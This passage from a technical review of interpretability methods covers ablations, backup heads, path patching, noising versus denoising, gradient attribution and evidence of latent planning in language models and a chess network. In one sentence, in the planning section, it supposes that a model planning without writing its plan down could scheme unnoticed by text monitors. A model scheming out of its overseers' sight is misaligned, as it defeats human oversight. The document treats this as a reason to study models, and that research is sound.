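The second search also adds little to the ablation, because deleting the 20 connections had already reduced the full model's faithfulness to between 1% and 6%. If the whole remaining network can hardly do the task, a search for a smaller part that can is likely to fail, unless it happens to leave out components that oppose the answer. A second search would be more useful where the behaviour survives the deletion, as it does in the name task.

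The deleted connections also included some from the start of the network, where information about the verb enters. A backup for a later step would need that information too. Deleting a shared early step can therefore hide the backup from the researcher by disabling it along with the main circuit.

### One head or the whole group

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared group ablations with single ones in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the objects usually are. They analysed only pictures for which the intact model could give both the usual colour and the colour shown, depending on the question. They then zeroed the heads that promoted the answer from memory and counted how often the model switched to the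 colour in the picture.

In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 such heads together changed 68% of the answers, but ablating any one of them changed at most 9.4%. Of the answers that the group ablation changed, 85.5% did not change under any single-head ablation. In PaliGemma 3B, which had eight such heads, that share was only 35.3%, and ablating one head alone changed 59% of all the answers. Single ablations would therefore have missed most of the group's effect in Qwen-VL but found much of it in PaliGemma.

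These figures don't establish self-repair. Lietzow and colleagues found that single ablations reduced the model's preference for the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even when the answer stayed the same. Many small contributions can produce this pattern even if no head compensates for the loss of another. The researchers didn't test whether the remaining heads contributed more after an ablation.

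### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

A researcher can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. Yavuz did this for the two-step questions, where giving twelve neurons their activity from the first step often made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz measured the effect of replacing the activity in each of the 4,096 subsets of these neurons.

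Fewer than twelve neurons were usually enough to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. On some questions, a single neuron was enough.

Among questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This was more common when the intact model only narrowly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

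Altering either of the two subsets was enough to change the answer, so they are not backups for each other. If they were, altering one would leave the answer unchanged, because the other would still support it. The result shows that the answer can be disrupted in several ways, which matters to anyone who claims to have found *the* neurons responsible for it.

Yavuz found little sign of hidden redundancy within the groups. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a clear interaction, and the effect of a subset was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. If there were hidden backups, we would expect joint effects to exceed that sum. But Yavuz chose the neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which made hidden backups harder to find because a dormant backup has no such effect. Testing every subset of a group can't reveal backups outside it. Numerical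 imprecision of up to 0.5 logits could also have hidden small interactions.

### Too many combinations

The number of subsets doubles with each added component. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³, too many for any experiment to test. Including the MLP neurons would add many more.

Greedy searches and conditional co-ablation reduce the number of tests by examining only some combinations. Conditional co-ablation, for example, finds heads that respond when *S* is missing, but it can miss a second set of backups that stay inactive as long as the first set works. A researcher can add the first set to *S* and repeat the procedure, but cannot be sure of having found every set.

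Parameter decomposition instead tests a proposed explanation against many combinations of ablations during training. These methods split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding simple parts, with the network needing as few of them as possible on any given input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that if researchers check only that the needed parts can produce the output by themselves, a split could pass even if its parts had nothing to do with how the network works. The paper therefore requires that the output stay the same when researchers ablate any combination of the unneeded parts, partly or fully.

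*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that removing all the unneeded parts together is too weak a test, because it can hide effects that single ablations reveal. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. To rule out such cases, the method trains its parts to withstand both random ablations and ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

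This requirement also exposes some backups. If two parts can each do the same job, the network works without either one but not without both, so the method can't label both unneeded. But it can label one needed and the other unneeded, and the pressure to use as few parts as possible makes that outcome more likely. The resulting explanation would include the mechanism but could leave out its second copy.

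### What a large joint ablation can and can't isolate

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set of heads, *S*, but the set can be incomplete. With only one of the three name movers in *S*, the AUC was still 0.94. Irrelevant heads are a bigger problem, since adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Someone who suspects that a model lacks a mechanism will usually have no primary heads to supply, and Gong and colleagues treat finding them as a separate problem.

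Joint ablations can also do damage unrelated to the mechanism. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with eight heads chosen by a derivative method, GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher on only 18% of the prompts, against 71% when they ablated the listed backups instead. None of those eight heads was a listed backup, and removing them also disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much. A large drop after a joint ablation is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found the backup, unless comparable sets of heads do less damage and the model still works on other tasks.

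Removing more heads can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name-task circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of their 1,000 sentences, so a few unusual cases can't explain the result.

Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so these heads help. But if the circuit has also been ablated, removing them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. A researcher who ablated everything at once would see only the combined change, and could underestimate how much the model depends on the circuit.

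## What does freezing the backup, or restoring one component, show?

A joint ablation removes both a backup's response to the damage and whatever the backup does in the intact model, while freezing removes only the response. To freeze the later components, the researcher runs the intact model and saves their outputs. The researcher then runs the model again on the same input, ablates one component, and replaces the later components' outputs with the saved ones, so they can't change in response to the ablation.

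Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because a later head makes up 0.25 of the loss and the final normalisation makes up 0.05. With the later head frozen, the ablation lowers the logit by 0.45, and with the normalisation frozen too, by the full 0.5.

If a researcher freezes everything after the ablated head, including the normalisation, only the head's own term in the final sum changes, so the logit changes by exactly the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda used this to isolate the effect of the normalisation. They ablated a head with all later components frozen, once with the normalisation free to change and once with it frozen too. The two results differed substantially, and only the normalisation could account for the difference.

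Freezing everything also hides the effect of heads that influence the answer only through later heads, such as the duplicate-token heads in the name task. To study such a head, a researcher has to leave some later components unfrozen.

### Path patching

Path patching freezes all but a chosen route. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the name circuit, in four runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output.
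2. Run it on a sentence with three unrelated names and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original sentence again, giving the sending head its output from step 2 and freezing all other heads at their outputs from step 1. Record what the receiving component would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiving component to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

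If the receiver is the final residual stream, this measures the sender's effect on the logits without any other head in between. However, step 3 does not freeze the MLP layers or the normalisation, so an MLP layer that normally erases part of the sender's output can still erase less of it. The effects that Wang and colleagues call direct can therefore be smaller than those measured with everything frozen.

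Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look the same in an ordinary ablation. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

In both takeover and erasure, removing A's signal on the direct route lowers the logit, and removing it on the route through B raises the logit. These results therefore don't distinguish the two, and the researcher still has to check whether B was supporting the answer or opposing it.

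*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns the method into a general way to state claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. To counter self-repair with it, a researcher has to know or guess which paths the repair takes.

### Freezing the backups in GPT-2

Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and then froze various groups of eight heads at their intact outputs at the last position. The table shows how much further the logit difference fell.

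| Heads frozen | Further fall | Listed backups in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The eight listed backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| Top eight by damage once the name movers are gone | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top eight by a derivative method | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top eight by similarity of activity to the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |

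The figure for random heads varied so much between samples (a standard deviation of 0.37) that it is hard to distinguish from zero. The listed backups clearly compensate for the ablated name movers. Ablating the name movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.28. The total drop is 0.85 if the backups are also frozen, and 1.30 if they are ablated instead. The extra 0.45 is probably mostly what the backups already contribute in the intact model.

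Freezing can itself trigger repair. When the name movers are ablated, the listed backups' direct contribution rises by 1.11, but preventing that rise lowers the total by only 0.57. Components that weren't frozen presumably made up the difference.

The largest losses came from groups with few or no listed backups, so the size of the loss doesn't show whether a head is a backup. Freezing a head can do damage because the head would otherwise have taken over or stopped opposing the answer. When Gong and colleagues chose heads by the rise in their direct contribution, freezing them caused a loss of 1.62. That group repeatedly included L10H7, the negative name mover. When L10H7 is frozen at its normal output, it keeps suppressing "Mary" as strongly as it did when the name movers were promoting that name.

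Such a combination of activity may never occur on any real input, yet later layers compute from it. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in states unlike those in training. The problem disappears if everything downstream is frozen, because no later layer then computes from the unnatural state. It is most serious when researchers freeze only some components, as they must to find a particular backup.

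### Holding the normalisation fixed

Gong and colleagues also froze the normalisation throughout GPT-2 small. They saved the number that each normalisation step divides by in the intact run and reused it in every ablated run. With this change, conditional co-ablation ranked a listed backup above another head 98.3% of the time, up from 94.1%.

The listed backups kept 81% of the growth in their measured effect, so rescaling had not created the signal. For the other heads, average growth fell from about zero to clearly negative, probably because rescaling had made heads unrelated to the repair seem more important.

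This is one of the easier precautions because it doesn't require knowing where the backups are. But it removes only one source of repair, and later heads and neurons can still react.

### Restoring a component

A researcher can test whether a component is enough to produce the answer, rather than whether the model needs it. To do this, the researcher starts from a run in which the model gives a different answer and restores only that component.

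Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate noising and denoising with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Noising means running the Colosseum prompt but replacing one component's activity with its activity on the Louvre prompt, to see whether the model stops answering "Rome". This is a resample ablation with a carefully matched replacement. Denoising means running the Louvre prompt with one component's activity taken from the Colosseum prompt, to see whether the model now answers "Rome".

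The table shows how each test affects an output that depends on two components, A and B. In the additive case, each component supplies half of the output.

| Run | A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, with A corrupted | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | ½ |

When either A or B is enough to produce the answer, noising one at a time misses both. In the corrupted run, neither component works, so restoring either one brings the whole answer back. The researcher can therefore find both without changing two at once.

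Denoising one component fails to restore the output when the output also depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words, so restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron does not respond.

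Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so a researcher can find the whole chain by noising. Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head doesn't, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" without "Peace". A researcher who used only denoising would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

Whether restoring the head is enough can depend on the corrupted prompt. If we replace only "Nobel" with a random word, the prompt still contains "Peace", and restoring the head should be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest corrupting one word at a time to find out which component depends on which input.

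### Splitting the effect of an ablation

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how the two tests are related. Four runs are needed:

- *Y*₁₁: the normal run
- *Y*₀₀: the corrupted run
- *Y*₁₀: the normal run with the component corrupted
- *Y*₀₁: the corrupted run with the component restored

The effect of noising is *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀. The effect of denoising is *Y*₀₁ − *Y*₀₀, which they call the pure effect. The difference between the two is the interaction:

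interaction = *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₁ + *Y*₀₀

so that

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the normal input or the corrupted one. If either of two components is enough, the pure effect of each is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the noising effect is 0. If both are needed, the pure effect is 0, the interaction is 1 and the noising effect is 1. (These signs are the reverse of those for joint ablation, because the starting point here is a corrupted model to which the researcher adds things back.)

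For the name mover L9H9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a pure effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281:

2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

Restoring L9H9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain from any head in GPT-2 small. Corrupting it in the normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The corrupted sentences in this experiment use unrelated names, which probably helps explain the gap. Later heads that copy or suppress names from the sentence have no "Mary" to attend to, so they can't respond to L9H9's output as they normally would.

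### Which heads does each ranking miss?

The two tests rank the heads of the name circuit very differently. Ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
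| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 highest-ranked heads, the same number as in the published circuit. Ranking by noising would leave out L9H6, which looks harmful to the task when judged by ablation but has the second-largest effect when restored. Ranking by denoising would leave out L8H6, the head whose ablation does the most damage. It would also leave out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or supply information for detecting it. Restoring one of these heads has almost no effect because the later steps are still processing the wrong sentence.

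The two rankings can agree even when something is missing. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the sentence by swapping the two names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.509 when they used unrelated names. But with the swapped names, noising left all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. A name still occurs twice in the swapped sentence, so heads that help detect repetition probably do much the same thing in both sentences.

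The mathematics explains why similar prompts make the rankings agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = *d*ₘ · *H* · *d*ᵣ

where *d*ₘ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *d*ᵣ is the change in everything that reaches the same point without passing through the component, and *H* is the average curvature of the final score between them. If the prompts are almost alike, both changes are small and so is the interaction. It also vanishes if the later computation is linear.

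Some benchmarks test methods on small transformers whose weights are compiled directly from a program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such networks. A method could therefore do well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model in which later components compensate.

The interaction alone doesn't identify a component's role. It is negative for L10H10 and L9H0, though neither becomes more important when the name movers are ablated. It is positive for L3H0 because L3H0 helps only when other heads are present, and positive for L10H7 because other heads limit the harm it does.

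### Sufficient, but not what the model uses

Restoring a component can bring back the answer even if that component doesn't normally produce it. In the made-up network from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes nothing while the primary path works. But if a researcher disables both and then restores only the backup, the whole answer comes back.

That result depends on the backup being active but blocked further downstream. If the backup instead produces no output while the primary path works, denoising copies that lack of output into the corrupted run and gives a null result. A component that could take over after an ablation can therefore pass or fail this test, depending on whether the network blocks its effect downstream or prevents it from producing output at all.

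Restoring a late component can also make it seem responsible for work done by earlier components. In the Nobel example, the neuron's restored activity already reflects both words, because it comes from a run in which every earlier step worked. Likewise, L9H9's restored output already contains the right name, so restoring it can show that L9H9 delivers "Mary" to the output but not how the model selected "Mary" over "John".

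The logit difference can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted model often strongly favours a wrong answer, so a change that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering that answer's logit. This can make a component seem to restore the right answer, so they recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Gradient methods that allow for compensation

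Noising every component separately is often too expensive. Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates derivatives:

estimated effect = (activity on the corrupted prompt − activity on the normal prompt) · derivative of the score

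Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the derivative-based estimate of a component's total effect can be close to zero when its direct effect and its effect through later components almost cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through later components is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the derivative overestimates the effect through later components by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

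Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the derivative through that layer. This is equivalent to freezing the layer. In a 24-layer model where one layer supplies the whole response, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers:

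(1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 ≈ 0.05

The component now scores about five times as high as before. Kramár and colleagues examined three of the components whose ranking improved most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if later components were cancelling the direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain its low original estimate.

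GradDrop corrects errors in estimating the result of noising, but noising itself still misses components whose loss the model fully repairs. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to test, then noise the highest-ranked ones to remove mistakes. GradDrop might put a fully repaired component on the list, but the noising step would then remove it. GradDrop also doesn't find dormant backups well. On the intact GPT-2 small, it ranked a listed backup above another head only 66.5% of the time.

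Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe compensation inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If a researcher removes the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores.

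Derivatives miss this as well. If *s*ⱼ is the weight on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ is how strongly that weight affects the final score, the derivative with respect to the position's attention score is

*s*ⱼ × Σₖ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

For the first position, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, even though the head relies on it.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the weights when it calculates derivatives but leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the expression for the first position gives 0.005. Flattening them to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066 raises the result to 0.031, because the third position, which holds a different value, now has more weight. GIM also freezes the normalisation and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

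GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of a standard interpretability benchmark. But Edin and colleagues chose the flattening by trial and error, to approximate removing several attention scores together. None of GIM's three corrections deals directly with a separate head that takes over in a later layer.

### Finding AND, OR and additive connections

Noising and denoising miss different connections, so Chen and colleagues combine them. A researcher can then classify a connection as an AND gate if only noising detects it, an OR gate if only denoising does, and additive if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same framework and builds a separate circuit from each test.

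When Chen and colleagues applied the scheme to the name task, OR gates typically joined parts of the circuit in nearby layers. This fits the backup heads, which are in the same few layers as the name movers. AND gates almost always combined parts with different functions, as we would expect if those parts were successive steps in one process. Additive connections spanned the longest distances and often involved MLP layers.

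Real components don't fit neatly into these classes. L9H9 has an effect of 2.575 when restored (denoising) and 0.294 when ablated. With a cut-off of 0.2, both tests detect the head, so it counts as additive. With a cut-off of 0.3, only denoising detects it, so it counts as an input to an OR gate. The model can compensate for most of the head's contribution, whichever cut-off is used.

A researcher who uses both tests can still miss a backup. If the backup produces no output in either the normal or the corrupted run, copying its activity from one run into the other changes nothing. To find it, the researcher has to disable the components that keep it silent.

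## What have ablations shown about planning inside networks?

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could produce a rhyming line by improvising, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also plan by choosing the last word early and writing a line that leads up to it. People want to be able to rule out planning partly because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out, a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

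Intervention experiments have found planning in a few networks. Some would have missed it if the researchers had only removed one component and checked whether the network still succeeded.

### Rabbit, habit and green

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that stands in for the model's MLP layers and splits their activity into more interpretable features. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out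 to show that the model didn't plan.

They then intervened at the newline. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, the line ended in "green".

| Intervention at the newline | Last word | Does the line still rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit | yes |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit | yes |
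| Inject "green" | green | no |

The earlier words changed too. In the intact model, the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When those features were suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

If the researchers had checked only whether the second line still rhymed after they suppressed "rabbit", they would have recorded no change, even though they had removed one plan and the model had used another. With respect to the rhyme, this resembles preemption, since "habit" would have supplied a rhyme if "rabbit" had not. An unchanged rhyme after suppressing both words wouldn't rule out planning either, because a model with no plan left could still improvise a rhyme at the end of the line.

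The "green" experiment avoids this problem. A backup would restore the normal output, a rhyme with "grab it", so it would not make the line end in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, only the intervention at the newline affected the last word.

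Injecting a word at the newline shows that the model can write a line leading to that word, but not that it normally represents a word there in advance. The suppression experiment addresses this because it removed a representation the model had produced by itself. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or had planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

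### When the default answer is right anyway

A model may also reach the right output without a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel.

The researchers identified features for the planned word, such as "accountant", and set them to zero on examples that the model got right. The probability of the right article fell when that article was "an", but hardly changed when it was "a". "A" is much more common, and the smallest models produced it every time, so a model without its plan will still get "a biologist" right.

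The planning features were about equally numerous in the "a" and "an" examples. A researcher who tested only nouns that take "a" would have found that removing the features made almost no difference, and might have concluded that the model doesn't plan its nouns. The model may rely on the plan less in those sentences, but the features are still present, and the same kind of feature affects the choice of "an".

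When the researchers repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, the effects became much weaker. This suggests that the planning features work largely through later features that promote "a" or "an". They did not test for backups.

### Two places to read the rhyme from

Other groups have looked for the newline plan in models whose weights are public. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word. The table gives the results for four of their 14 models when they replaced the activity in every layer.

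| Model | Rhyme switched after patching the last word | Rhyme switched after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the newline. To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui patched the newline output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45, but no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the rhyme word and patched the top few together. Patching one, two or three heads almost never switched the rhyme, but patching five switched it 46% of the time, and 57% in a stricter version that used path patching. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

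Ablating only single heads would have given a null result for every head tested, even though the position clearly carries the rhyme. The jump between three and five heads doesn't establish self-repair, because Ma and Rui didn't measure how the remaining heads responded.

Ma and Rui conclude that all the other models rely on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. Their null results at the newline support this, but the original rhyme word was still in place when they patched the newline, so the models could still get the rhyme from it at later tokens. If a model gave both positions equal weight, we would expect its rhyme to follow the patched newline at least some of the time. The near-zero rates therefore suggest that the newline has little influence while the word is available. They don't show whether the newline could supply the rhyme if the word were unavailable.

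Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, put that question to Gemma 3 27B. They prevented the model from attending to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. With either one blocked, the model still rhymed and planned well. With both blocked, it could no longer do the task properly. This is the clearest test for a backup in any of the rhyme studies, and it found one: each position can largely stand in for the other. (It doesn't show that what they carry is a plan. With both blocked, the model has lost track of what to rhyme with, and an improvising model would fail too.)

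The same caution applies to patching the last word of the first line. This changes which word the second line has to rhyme with, so it would change the rhyme whether the model plans or improvises. Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words leading up to the rhyme. They steered 23 models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, removed the last word of the resulting second line, and had the model complete that line without seeing the first. If the model had written the line to lead up to "light", for example, it should often choose a word with that sound even though it no longer had a first line to rhyme with. Models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original one, and the researchers conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan.

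*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a more negative result for couplets. Steering the rhyme features of the larger Qwen-3 models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words written under steering made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. In this test, unlike the earlier one, steering was still on when the model chose its last word, which may have left the intermediate words with less to contribute.

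The most careful null result is in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). Jacopin replaced Gemma 2 2B's activity at the newline, in every layer, with activity from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The next line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

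Jacopin also checked that the intervention had an effect. The two newline states were measurably different, and the patched model began its line with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 times normally. Patching in a prompt's own activity changed nothing, as expected. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. That wording is right, partly because this experiment also left the rhyme word in place. The result tightly limits what the newline does while the model can still read the rhyme word, but the experiment didn't test whether the two positions back each other up.

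### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, a plan is a sequence of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. This network is a 15-layer transformer that picks a move in a single forward pass, without external search. It treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

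In one of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should contain information about the rook move, and that information should affect its choice to move the knight to g6.

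They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles. For each one, they made a slightly altered board, for instance by adding a piece, and copied the activity on one square from the altered board into the run on the original board. They measured the change in the log odds of the right first move, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. In layer 10, copying the activity on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. This largest effect averaged only 0.55.

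The effect was visible because the researchers used each puzzle's known solution to choose the square. The third move lands on h4 in one puzzle and elsewhere in another. If these squares were spread evenly over the board, patching h4 every time would hit the right one in only 1 puzzle out of 64.

The choice of puzzles also mattered, because a network can find a good move from a familiar pattern without working out what follows, and removing its look-ahead would then change little. Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and chose altered boards that changed Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker network. Both steps made it less likely that simple pattern recognition could produce the same answer.

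Jenner and colleagues next looked for the heads that use this information. One head in layer 12 often attends from the first move's square to the third move's square. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller. They say other heads may carry the same information, but did not test whether those heads compensate.

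A broader ablation had a more widespread effect. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, including 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles where the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped all the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, except for its link to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

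These interventions, like the injection of "green", tested a prediction about which part of the network should matter and what should change. Removing one component and checking whether Leela still plays the right move would have been a much weaker test. If the network gives the right move a probability of 95%, the average loss of 1.88 in log odds lowers that to 74%, and Leela still plays the move. The move might also survive because another head passed on the plan or because a pattern led to the same move.

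In Leela, patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparably large effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but one of their suggestions is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. If so, the network could represent the reply, and patching could remove it, yet the first move would still look just as good.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the experiments on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The network's middle layers already favour the right move, but its later layers replace it, usually with a quieter one. Intervening on look-ahead gave much the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. When the researchers steered the network away from its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela was therefore looking ahead even where its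 final move did not show it. Removing the look-ahead and checking only whether Leela found the right move would have shown no change, because Leela was already playing the wrong move.
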